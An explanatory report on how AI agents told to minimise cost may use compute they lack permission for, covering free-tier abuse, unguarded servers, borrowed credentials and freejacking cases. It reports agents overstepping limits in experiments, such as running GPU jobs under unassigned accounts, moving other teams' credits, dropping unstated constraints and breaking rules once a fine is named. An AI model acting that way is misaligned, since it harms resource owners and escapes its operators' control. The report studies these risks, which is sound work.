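# Cost-minimizing AI agents and the use of free or unguarded computing resources

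## What counts as free, open or idle compute, and whose permission matters

AI agents are language models that act through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a cloud account, over many steps. Their work uses compute, which here means processor and graphics-chip time, minutes on services that build and test software, and calls to AI models that other companies host. An agent's operator, the person or organization that runs it and pays its bills, often wants to spend little on compute, and may instruct, score or train the agent to finish at the lowest cost. A cost-minimizing agent will eventually come across compute that costs its operator nothing. Companies give some of it away to attract customers, but some is on machines that are accessible only because nobody secured them, and whose owners never agreed to share them.

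Suppose a university research group has 200,000 scanned pages to turn into searchable text and summaries. It gives an agent $50, enough for a small part of the job, and tells it to prefer free resources. The agent finds a hosted AI model with a free monthly allowance and a cloud company's trial credit, which the group has already claimed once. It also finds a server on the university network that runs a model and requires no password, and, in a shared folder, an access key to another department's cloud account. None of the four would add to the group's bill, and the instruction gives no reason to prefer one over another.

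### What an agent can reach

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. A tool is software that the model can call, and a credential is a password, key or token that authorizes a call. The model chooses tools largely from short written descriptions, reads the results and revises its plan. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this loop as the main difference from earlier, more rigidly programmed agents.

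*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists nine kinds of resource that such tools can access. Several relate directly to compute: the command line, the network, stored credentials, cloud accounts, code repositories and build systems. An agent may have access to all of these at once because its operator set it up for many different tasks.

Credentials also tend to give more access than any single task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that has to summarize the open issues in one repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The task requires two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository its user can open.

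### How providers sell compute and give it away

Cloud companies rent out machines by the hour or the second, and machines with graphics chips cost far more than ordinary ones. Build services charge by the minute. AI companies charge for model calls, usually by the amount of text that goes in and out, or sell a subscription with an allowance. Providers also set quotas, which cap how much an account may use in a given period. A customer who is willing to pay for more must still ask the provider to raise the quota, and the provider may refuse. An official route is an approved way of getting more compute, such as a quota request or a budget extension.

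In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 64 AI services with some form of free access. Of these, 51 had a free tier, a standing allowance that often renews each month; the coding tool Kiro, for instance, gives 50 credits a month. Twenty-four offered a free trial, which ends after a set time or amount of use, and 18 gave promotional credits for an action such as signing up. Many services had more than one of these.

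A service enforces these limits by account. When a request arrives, the service checks the credentials, finds the account they belong to, checks that account's remaining quota, runs the model and records the use. The terms of a trial, however, normally limit it to one per person or organization, and the software may have no reliable way to tell that two accounts belong to the same person.

### Four grades of access

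Compute that costs the operator nothing falls into four grades, according to what its owner has agreed to.

Grade one is compute that a provider chooses to pay for and offer free, and that the user consumes within the terms. A programmer who tests a hobby project with a code-hosting site's free build minutes is using grade-one compute. So is the research group, if its agent uses up the hosted model's monthly allowance and then stops.

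In grade two the offer is genuine but the use goes beyond its terms. A common example is signing up for a second trial when the provider allows one per person. The provider pays for the second trial without having agreed to. Using a resource for a purpose the provider did not intend also belongs in this grade. Hou and colleagues relay a report about a project that turned the customer-support chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, into a back end for programming tools. Anyone could talk to the chatbot for free, but the chain had provided it to answer customers' questions.

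Grade three is unguarded compute, meaning a machine or service that outsiders can use because no password, limit or check stops them. The server on the university network is an example, as is a neighbour's Wi-Fi without a password. Using it raises the owner's electricity or cloud bill, or slows work for the people who bought it. An idle machine still has an owner, who may want it back while someone else's job is running. Some owners leave a service open on purpose, such as a public demonstration, and using it as intended is grade one. A missing password doesn't show whether the owner meant to allow access, which is one reason the law has to consider more than whether a password was in place.

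Grade four is compute that the agent reaches with someone else's credentials, such as the other department's key. The account holder, who may be a colleague, pays. Belak, in *Cryptojacking*, warns companies that an intruder who mines cryptocurrency in their cloud accounts can leave them with a large bill. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built simulated office tasks that each included a forbidden or doubtful shortcut. One shortcut was to run a GPU job under an account that nobody had assigned to the agent. A related shortcut, which needed no borrowed key, was to move cloud credits from another team without the finance department's approval. This might not change the company's total bill, but it would leave the other team short of credits.

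Grades two and four can also overlap. A person who breaks into a stranger's free account uses up the stranger's allowance while the provider covers the cost.

Appropriation is any use of a computing resource beyond what its owner has allowed, even if no technical barrier prevented it. The external cost is the part of the cost that falls on anyone other than the operator.

Security researchers have names for some of these practices. Freejacking is mining cryptocurrency on free tiers and trial accounts, so that the provider bears the cost. Cryptojacking is mining on other people's machines or cloud accounts without permission. LLMjacking, from "large language model", is using someone else's paid access to AI models, usually through stolen keys or exposed servers.

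The meanings of freejacking and LLMjacking vary somewhat by source. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ties freejacking to cryptocurrency mining. Morin (2022), in *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions*, applies the word to trial accounts on build services, and Clark (2023), in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, extends it to any abuse of free services for financial gain. The security company Sysdig, which coined LLMjacking, uses it in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* for any illegal access to a model, but its later explainer (Sysdig, 2026) mentions only stolen credentials.

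These names mostly describe what the intruder does with the compute, while the grades depend on the owner's consent and so also cover harmless-looking work. If the research group's agent claimed a second trial to read scanned pages, the provider would lose as much credit as it would to a cryptocurrency miner.

### Price, access and permission

Price, access and permission are easy to confuse. Price is what the operator pays for a resource, access is whether a request for it succeeds, and permission is whether its owner has agreed to this use by this user.

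| Grade | Price to the operator | Does a request succeed? | Has the owner agreed? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free offer, within its terms | Zero | Yes | Yes | Provider, by choice |
| 2. Free offer, beyond its terms | Zero | Yes, unless the provider notices | No | Provider |
| 3. Unguarded compute | Zero | Yes | No, unless the owner meant it for the public | Owner |
| 4. Someone else's credentials | Zero | Yes, until the holder cancels them | No | Account holder or another team |

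An agent can usually find the price of a resource on a price list or billing page and check access with a test request. Permission is harder to establish because it tends to depend on terms of service, a company policy, or the wishes of an administrator who never wrote them down. Parkinson and colleagues note that in ordinary deployments, the part of an agent that plans its actions cannot see even the agent's technical authority. Technical authority is narrower than permission in the sense used here. For example, a sign-up page that accepts a second trial authorizes it technically, even though the terms may forbid it.

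*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent security, makes the same separation in different words. It distinguishes what an agent is technically able to do, the role its operator has assigned, and the authority it has. An agent may therefore have a working tool that it has no right to use. For example, a research agent may be able to compose a valid order to a stockbroker but not be authorized to place it.

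A price of zero makes the problem harder to spot, because most financial controls track spending. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task whose rules allow one active worker, meaning one extra agent or process running on its behalf. Four aliases each enrol a free worker. A spending monitor records four purchases at no cost, all under the limit, but the task now has four times the workers its rules allow. Hou and colleagues describe the same effect in AI services, where each request can pass its checks while the combined use exceeds what one person is allowed.

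Zhu and Wang also checked whether existing formats for agents carry the missing information. They took 32 excerpts from five public sources, four of them protocols for payments, shopping, tool use and communication between agents, and searched each excerpt for 39 items that their own system needs before it lets an agent use a newly acquired resource. The excerpt lacked the item in 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations. The list is demanding, and some items are records that only a system like theirs would keep, so the figure exaggerates how much an ordinary operator lacks. The result is still fair evidence that a protocol can handle a purchase correctly without establishing whether the agent may use what it bought.

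An agent can read a service's terms. Hou and colleagues did so for the 62 services whose terms they could obtain, and found that 58 explicitly prohibit at least one practice such as automated access, account sharing or resale. Thirty-five had a restriction on multiple accounts or repeated claims of free allowances, and the other 27 did not address the matter. The researchers recorded those gaps as "not stated, not permission", which seems the right default for an agent too.

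An agent may read the rules and still not follow them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed 83 runs in which an agent had clearly taken a shortcut to finish its task. In 69 of them, the agent had first opened the policy or another document that set the boundary. Missing information therefore cannot explain most of these cases, although the rules did permit the shortcut in a minority of the test runs.

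### Ability, tendency and human direction

Evidence about agents and other people's compute bears on three different questions: whether an agent can obtain such resources, whether it tends to do so without being asked, and whether a person directed it to do so in a given case. People often quote a finding on one of these questions as if it settled another.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do simplified versions of the steps an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing identity checks at financial services and buying compute from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early steps, obtaining money and compute. AISI cautions that success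 on a simplified task does not guarantee success in a real setting. But models have improved considerably since summer 2025, so failures in these tests are weak evidence that today's agents would fail. The tests also involve compute that the agent pays for, so they are only indirect evidence about its ability to obtain compute without paying.

Measuring tendency requires a different test, in which the agent has a legitimate way to finish the task and nobody suggests an illegitimate one. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and looked for power-seeking, which they define to include acquiring more resources than the task needs. Diverting processor time from other programs would count. After correcting for errors by the AI judges that scored the runs, they estimated rates of power-seeking between 0 and about 5%, depending on the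 model. The test detected power-seeking every time the prompt explicitly asked for it, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the low rates.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a similar overall rate, with agents taking shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), but the rate depended strongly on circumstances. When the shortcut was forbidden and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs, compared with 37 of 210 when the official route was blocked. Tests run with the official route open may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do once its budget has run out. Neither experiment tested agents instructed to spend as little as possible.

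Human direction is the easiest of the three to overlook because so much of the documented abuse is automated. Unit 42 describes a group in South Africa whose software, at its peak, opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute to mine cryptocurrency on free resources. The registrations were automated, but people wrote the software for that purpose. The same is true of the 513 open-source projects in which Hou and colleagues found free AI access repackaged for use by other programs. These cases show that free offers are valuable to people determined to exploit them, but they are not evidence that an agent would do the same unprompted.

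Operators also direct their agents to different degrees. An operator who tells an agent to claim a second trial has made the decision, and the agent carries it out. The research group with its scanned pages only asked for free resources. If its agent used the other department's key, the group would have given the agent a reason to do so without choosing the act itself, and might be dismayed to hear of it. Few published cases are exactly like this. People directed most of the documented abuse, and most recorded incidents with agents began with some instruction other than to save money.

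## How an instruction to save money changes which compute an agent chooses

Operators have good reason to tell agents to save money, because agents without that instruction often spend far more than a task needs. In May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account and asked it to index DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. The agent's first message to the network's volunteers, quoted in Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". It then reapplied its setup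 template several times, which duplicated the whole arrangement.

The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 appeared on their card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Online commenters estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. In a message to the volunteers, the operator said the cost was too high and promised to start a smaller agent with a restricted key.

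This agent had permission to use everything it rented, so the case is an example of waste, not appropriation. It shows why an operator might put a cost limit in the next agent's instructions. Spending is also hard to monitor from outside. AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ, so a budget alert may arrive after the money is spent. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat in which 21% of enterprises could not stop runaway agent spending in real time.

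Less dramatic waste is common. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times per problem, and counted tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. All the models underestimated their own token use when asked to predict it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined 221 runs by two smaller models on research tasks and judged that 68% of the tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

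Users respond to such bills partly by shopping around. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. It sorted the posts by which aspect of the agent they discussed and whether the agent had delivered what the user cared about. Consumption and billing had the lowest success rate of the 18 aspects, at 35%. One user had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day that only looked for scheduled work.

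In a close reading of 240 sampled excerpts, the researchers found that people who had settled their cost problem had usually moved their spending to where they could predict it, rather than finding a cheaper agent. One person who compared subscriptions got more use out of a $40 monthly plan than out of $100 worth of accounts elsewhere. The sample covered many subjects besides cost, so it shows a theme in what people wrote but can't show how many users did this. In the published examples, people moved between legitimate products. An agent that chooses for itself may have more sources to pick from, including ones like the second trial and the open server in the research group's case.

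### Instructions, running budgets and training rewards

The simplest way to make an agent consider cost is to add a line to its instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, for instance, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told a simulated purchasing agent to prioritize cost-consciousness and solid delivery times. The effect of such a line varies from model to model. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) prompted two models to assign parts of a task to other models with different prices. GPT-5 passed most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, regardless of cost.

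An operator can also show the agent a running budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of difficult web-research questions and capped how often it could use each of its two tools, search and browse. The agent averaged 13.77 searches per question with a cap of 30 and 14.24 with a cap of 100. More than tripling the cap barely changed how much it searched because it did not know how many uses it had left.

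The researchers then added a tracker, a few lines after each tool result showing how many uses the agent had made and how many remained. With the tracker and a cap of 10, the agent answered 12.8% of the questions correctly at 6.8 cents a question. Without it, the agent had needed a cap of 100 and 9.9 cents a question to reach 12.6%. With the tracker and a cap of 100, accuracy rose to 14.6%. The tracker therefore helped the agent pace itself, which sometimes meant using more of its allowance. In the tracker's text, the researchers urged the agent to make the best use of what was available, rather than telling it to save.

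Showing models prices and balances does not guarantee thrift either. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that models which could see the cost of calls and their remaining budget did not reliably make fewer calls as the cost rose. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models sets of six problems to solve on a shared budget, either without tools or as agents with a visible balance. They compared each result with what the model could have achieved under the best division of the budget, calculated afterwards from its record on each problem alone. The models fell short in 71 of 72 combinations of model, setting, subject and budget. Some gap is inevitable because the comparison uses hindsight, but when working without tools under the looser budget, three of the six models would have done better by giving every problem an equal share.

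A running budget also counts only the costs that someone has entered. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the cost of a question is the cost of its tokens plus, for each tool, the number of calls times the price per call. A tool with a price of zero adds nothing to the tool cost, no matter who owns the machine it runs on.

The most lasting method is to train the model on cost. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The basic cost-aware score is:

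score = success − λ × cost

The score is success (1 or 0) minus λ (lambda) times the cost, so a larger λ makes cost count more. If λ is 0.01 per dollar, a success that costs $30 scores 0.70 and one that costs $120 scores −0.20. Doing nothing scores zero, so the model may learn to give up on expensive tasks.

Researchers have changed the formula to avoid this. *xRouter* (2025), a method for teaching a model when to call more expensive models, uses success × (K − λ × cost), where K is a fixed bonus. A failure scores zero regardless of its cost, and cheaper successes score higher. Su and colleagues likewise count cost only when the task succeeds. Ye and colleagues multiply the value of the result by an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and they set the partial credit for failures low enough that no failure can outscore a success.

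Ye and colleagues also measure tool use against an estimate, fixed before training, of how many calls each task needs, so one extra call on a three-call task counts for more than one on a ten-call task. They penalize repeated calls twice and add a penalty for evidence the agent should have gathered but did not. These precautions are meant to keep the agent from abandoning its tools, as a comparison model trained with a more conventional efficiency reward drifted towards making no tool calls at all. Their own models kept using tools, and in five of six configurations they beat the original models on GAIA, a test of long research tasks, with fewer calls.

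Whether an agent told to save money will favor someone else's compute depends largely on how "cost" is measured. Ye and colleagues count calls, including calls to a stranger's server. Su and colleagues convert tokens into dollars at commercial prices, even for open models that are free to download and run. Neither measure gives an agent much reason to prefer an unguarded machine to a paid one that does the same work, but a score based on the operator's actual bill does. None of these formulas has a term for permission, because the researchers chose the tools and allowed the agent to use all of them.

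### A choice that leaves out the owner's costs

Consider an agent that compares sources of compute only by what each will cost its operator. For every source it works out:

operator's expected cost = price + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

When an agent is told to save money, the costs it imposes on others affect its choice of compute only if somebody turns them into a price or a penalty. Similarly, a factory that pays nothing for its smoke has no financial reason to reduce it.

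In this illustrative example, a job needs 100 machine hours at $2.50 each. The operator is entitled to a free trial that covers 20 of them, so the other 80 cost $200. The agent also finds a free source that it has no permission to use. Using it carries a 5% chance of a $1,000 penalty, such as a fee or the loss of an account. The last column of the table assumes that an hour on the owner's machine is also worth $2.50.

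| Plan | Price | Expected penalty | Operator's expected cost | Cost to an owner who did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy all 100 hours | $250 | $0 | $250 | $0 |
| Use the trial, buy 80 hours | $200 | $0 | $200 | $0 |
| Use the trial, take 80 hours without permission | $0 | $50 | $50 | $200 |

The agent ranks the third plan first by a margin of $150. The 80 hours of computing still cost $200, but the machine's owner pays instead. If the machine would otherwise have been idle, the owner may lose less, perhaps little more than the cost of electricity. The agent's ranking would be the same in either case because it doesn't count the owner's loss.

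The agent's choice would reverse only if the expected penalty exceeded $200. That would require a penalty above $4,000 if the chance of incurring it is 5%, or a chance above 20% if the penalty is $1,000.

The penalty needed to deter the agent also grows with the size of the job. If the task needed 1,000 hours and the trial still covered 20, the paid hours would cost $2,450, and the penalty would have to exceed $49,000. The threshold also depends on how likely the agent thinks a penalty is. If it estimated the chance in the original example at 1% instead of 5%, the threshold would be $20,000.

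### Permission as a filter or as a penalty

Alternatively, the agent can first remove every source it isn't permitted to use, then pick the cheapest plan using those that remain. In the example, it buys 80 hours for $200. Because the unpermitted source is never ranked, neither its price nor the odds of getting caught can affect the result.

A very large penalty would usually lead to the same choice as a filter, but it has to be large enough for every job the agent will ever do and every estimate of the risk it might make. A filter requires none of those numbers, but the agent must know whether it has permission, and the examples in section one show how often it doesn't. An agent that treats "unknown" as "no" will sometimes forgo compute that the owner would gladly have lent. The operator can recover some of that compute by having the agent ask for permission.

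A filter can also leave the agent unable to finish the job. Suppose the operator in the example allows only $150, which buys 60 hours. With the 20 hours from the trial, the agent has 80 of the 100 hours it needs. It can deliver part of the work or request more money through an official route, but it cannot complete the job within both the budget and the filter. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists budget limits among the conditions that can make obeying a rule infeasible and an unauthorized shortcut attractive. This fits Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' finding that shortcuts were more common when the official route was closed.

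Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment comes close to testing whether agents treat a rule as a filter or a penalty. Their agent had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. When the prompt stated that the law required certified suppliers for purchases of this size but mentioned no fine, 10 of 12 models chose a certified supplier every time. The other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials.

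The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but the other seven complied less often. Compliance fell most for Gemini 3 Flash (from 100% to 34%) and Gemma 4 31B (from 100% to 48%).

This is the opposite of what would happen if the agents compared only expected costs. With no fine, breaking the rule costs nothing, so they would always have bought from the $2,800 supplier, and a small fine should have made them slightly less likely to do so. Okamoto and colleagues compare their result with a study of daycare centres by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, in which a fine for late pickup made more parents late, apparently because they came to see the fine as a price. Several of the models seem to have shifted similarly, from treating the rule as a filter to treating it as one more cost.

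The added sentence also revealed that enforcement was weak, and the experiment's main comparison can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the fine. The agent was also buying toner from cheaper suppliers who were willing to sell, which differs from using other people's compute without permission. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a stated penalty to keep a cost-minimizing agent away from such compute, because a model that would have obeyed a plain prohibition may instead weigh the penalty against the savings.

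### How this differs from instrumental convergence

Discussions of AI systems that acquire resources often start from instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-directed systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, whatever their goals, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and included resource acquisition among the aims that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably share. Money and compute help with most goals, so an agent can want more of them without valuing them for their own sake.

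Turner and colleagues formalized part of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied simplified decision problems in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They proved that in problems with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. The theorems describe optimal behaviour, which training may not produce in a language model.

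Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), found some truth in the thesis that agents with many different goals will tend to seek power, but questioned how much it predicts. Which option gives an agent more power often depends on its goals, so an observer who doesn't know them may be unable to rank the options by power. Tarsney thought the thesis more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and a script that rents machines to read scanned pages is not such an agent.

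The mechanism in the worked example depends on much weaker assumptions than instrumental convergence does. A cost minimizer replaces a priced input with an unpriced one. It may use exactly 100 hours, release the machine and keep nothing. It need not care about its own future, and its goal can be as narrow as finishing one job for less money. Doubts about whether AI systems will seek power are therefore weak evidence that a cost instruction is harmless.

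The two accounts also predict different behaviour. If an agent takes compute because it lacks cheap alternatives, it should do so more often when permitted compute is expensive and stop when permitted compute is free. An agent that seeks resources for their general usefulness would keep seeking more even when it had enough for its current task. Part of Azarm and colleagues' definition of power-seeking is taking more than the task needs. A test based only on that part would miss an agent that takes no more than it needs but takes it without the owner's permission.

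An agent told to save money may acquire or use more compute than its immediate task needs because of the prices it faces. If it is responsible for next month's jobs as well as today's, it may save money by claiming free credit early and holding on to it. A zero price also removes the reason to be frugal. An agent that would carefully plan 100 paid hours on a machine might let a free one run for 500 to get a slightly better result.

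### Whether "cheap" already means "cheap and allowed"

An obvious objection is that a well-trained model doesn't minimize cost so literally. An employee told to keep travel expenses down will book a cheaper hotel but won't ride the train without a ticket, even if nobody mentioned that limit. Language models learn from text by people who understand such requests, and developers train them further to follow the law and respect what users intend. On this view, models already take "cheap" to mean "cheap and allowed", so the formula in the worked example doesn't describe any agent that has been built.

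The toner experiment partly supports this reply. Ten models paid $2,400 more than they had to, even though they were told to watch costs and faced no fine. But their instructions also directly told them to comply. When the prompt said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering purchases over $1,000, compliance ranged from 100% for one model to 19% for another. An agent looking for compute will often encounter rules in this weaker form, as a line in a provider's terms that nobody has told it to follow.

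*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports a case that is harder to reconcile with the objection. An agent received a firm's records and a task that involved contacting people, only 14 of whom were eligible. The firm's obligations were the same throughout, but when a vague prompt left out the constraints, the agent contacted as many as 220 people. Which constraint it dropped depended on the firm's data. In one variant, ignoring a rule about how the firm classified people would have enlarged the pool from 14 to 94, and ignoring consent would have enlarged it to 140. The agent broke the classification rule and respected consent. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* concludes that the agent gives up whichever constraint adds the fewest candidates when ignored. The task involved contacts, not compute, but the agent clearly did not observe every limit that the prompt left unstated.

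Neither experiment varies the cost instruction, although the dispute is about its effect. A decisive test would give agents the same job, the same permitted compute and the same unauthorized source, and change only whether the prompt mentioned saving money. If agents take "cheap" to include "allowed", adding "spend as little as possible" should not make them appropriate compute more often. A second test would raise the price of the permitted compute. An agent that considers only permitted options should behave the same at $2.50 an hour and at $25, while one that weighs penalties against savings should use the unauthorized source more often at the higher price.

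The test would also have to record whether the agent had read the owner's rules. An agent that never looked for them has a different fault from one that read them and used the resource anyway. The researchers could put the rule in the prompt in some runs and only in the provider's terms in others. They could also make an authorized source of compute available in every run, so that a tight budget did not force the agent to break the rules.

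In a separate experiment on the effect of training, researchers could train two copies of one model to save money. The first copy's score would be based on the operator's bill, and the second's would charge for all compute at a standard rate. They would then offer both copies a free source of compute that neither was permitted to use or had encountered in training. If the first copy used it more often, the cause would be what its score counted as cost, and the model's common-sense understanding of "cheap" would not have been enough to correct the problem.

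## Free tiers and trial accounts: how they are overused and how providers respond

The 20 trial hours in the worked example cost the operator nothing because a cloud company paid for them in the hope of gaining a customer. AI companies do the same. In Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent Native World*, a 2026 interview, Emily Glassberg Sands of the payments company Stripe said that AI companies now spend on free trials and credits much as companies used to spend on advertising. Older software companies could give away trials generously because each extra user cost them very little, but an AI company pays for the processing behind every request, even if the user never buys anything.

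### What a free offer assumes

A provider that sets a free allowance expects each person to take only one, and most people to use a small part of it. GitHub's free plan included 2,000 build minutes a month when Morin examined it in 2022. A hobbyist whose five-minute test runs once a day uses about 150 minutes a month, while a program that runs continuously uses all 2,000 in about 33 hours. If most users resemble the hobbyist, the plan costs GitHub far less than it would if everyone used the full allowance. Heroku, which hosts web applications, put free applications to sleep when they were idle, so a hobby site with few visitors used little computing time.

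The provider also needs some free users to pay eventually. Sands described an AI company that spent $25 on each free trial and saw 4% of trials turn into paid subscriptions, which works out at $625 per paying customer. When Stripe looked more closely, the great majority of the trial users turned out to be people who had never meant to pay. A simple formula shows how such users raise the cost:

cost per paying customer = cost per trial ÷ (genuine share of trials × share of genuine users who pay)

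The table keeps the $25 trial and assumes, for illustration, that 20% of genuine users pay.

| Genuine share of trials | Cost per paying customer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $125 |
| 50% | $250 |
| 20% | $625 |

The last row matches the company's figure, although Sands did not give the exact share of genuine users. At $20 a month, the price of the coding tool Cursor's entry plan, a customer brings in $125 in a little over six months but takes more than two and a half years to bring in $625. Genuine users behave the same way in every row, so the trial becomes a bad investment only because of the other people who sign up.

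### The PURPLEURCHIN mining operation

Freejacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on free accounts. Providers don't expect one group to open thousands of accounts, use as much of each as it can and never become a customer. In October 2022, Morin, a researcher at the security company Sysdig, described one such operation, which Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN. According to TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials*, it was the largest mining operation Sysdig had seen.

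Sysdig's scanning software flagged a suspicious package on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. The Docker Hub account that published it dated from April 2022 and held more than 130 packages. Together, these packages opened accounts, ran cryptocurrency miners and tracked the earnings.

Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, another build service. Some news stories reported 300 GitHub accounts and over a million function calls (runs of a small program on a provider's machines) a day. Neither number is in Morin's report, which lists about 40 GitHub usernames, so "more than 30" is the better figure for GitHub, and the number of function calls is unconfirmed.

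Morin estimated that each GitHub account cost the provider $15 a month and each account at the other services $7 to $10. If every account used its full allowance, the total would be roughly $21,000 to $29,000 a month, nearly all of it at Heroku and Buddy. Morin used the prices charged to paying customers, so the providers probably spent less than this on machines and electricity. At those prices, the miners gained $137 from about $103,000 of GitHub's services.

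The poor return puzzled Sysdig. The group was mining obscure coins such as Tidecoin, and Morin suggested that it might be practising before moving to more valuable ones. It might also have wanted to control a small currency's network or to distract from another crime.

In January 2023, Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reported over 130,000 accounts across several providers, including 100,723 at Heroku, about 50 times as many as Sysdig had found there. Unit 42 analysed more than 250 gigabytes of data from the group's software and access logs, and traced the group's activity back to August 2019.

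The two counts are compatible because the GitHub projects that Morin observed were in use for only a day or two, so the group could have opened far more accounts over the years than it ran at any one time. Unit 42 did not measure how much each account used, but if each of the Heroku accounts had used a single month's allowance, the cost at Morin's rates would have been between $0.7 million and $1 million.

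Unit 42 also found that the group had left bills unpaid. One of the largest balances it found was $190, but the researchers suspected that others were larger. They were confident that the group had opened some accounts with false personal and card details. Requiring a card therefore doesn't guarantee that the provider can collect what it is owed.

### Repackaging free access to AI models

In a later case, which Clark described in 2023, miners got free access to Google's Vertex AI platform through online courses. They still used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but access to AI models has since become valuable in itself.

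Hou and colleagues studied a practice they call LLM service freeloading. An AI company lets people use a model for free through its website or app. Someone else then writes a program that takes requests from other software, sends them to the model through that free channel and returns the answers, which violates the company's terms of service. This gives the other software the kind of access that developers would normally get through a paid API. The definition excludes programs that rely only on paid subscriptions, official APIs or models on the user's own computer.

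To find such programs, the researchers first examined 100 code repositories by hand and judged that 76 fitted the definition. They then ran 24 queries on GitHub and removed duplicates and lists of resources, which left 5,032 candidates. They screened these for software that accepted requests in a common format, used an AI coding agent to trace where the requests went, and checked whether the service that received them was free. Of the 510 candidates that passed, they kept 507 after reviewing them by hand. Merging these with the first group and removing duplicates gave 513 projects with 1,588 separate paths to 64 AI services.

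The researchers also reviewed a random sample of 100 rejected candidates and found two that should have been included. If that rate held for all rejected candidates, the screening missed about 90 projects, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. Projects outside GitHub would add to the total.

Of the 513 projects, 93.0% were new in 2026, and between 78 and 91 appeared each month from August to October. Some of this growth was older code in new projects, since 283 projects contained changes made before the project was created. One project had more than 75,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, but three-quarters had fewer than ten. The study counted software rather than usage, so it can't show how much compute these projects consumed.

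On 304 of the paths (19.1%), the program could select or rotate accounts, which lets someone with several accounts use all their allowances through one connection. Many of the remaining paths still conflicted with providers' terms in other ways. As section one noted, 58 of the 62 services with available terms explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices the researchers examined. Fifty restricted passing the service on to others, though some of these restricted only commercial resale.

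The most common restriction, imposed by 57 of the 62 services, was on automated access, which Hou and colleagues define to include scripts and browser automation that submit prompts or collect answers. An agent can therefore break the terms without opening a second account. If the research group's agent used a free chat website to summarize its scanned pages, it might breach the terms on the first page, even within one person's allowance. Some companies also offer free allowances through their official APIs, which are meant for software, and an agent should look for those first.

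Other people sell the access they collect. *Free tokens for sale*, published in August 2026 by the sign-in and identity software company Okta, describes a reseller that charged 5% to 15% of the official price for calls to Anthropic's models. The reseller said it pooled accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 Amazon was offering new cloud customers. A page the reseller had left exposed showed 881 users. Hou and colleagues cite a similar case at Kilo Code, a coding tool, where attackers opened thousands of accounts to claim free credits and then sold the accounts or the access.

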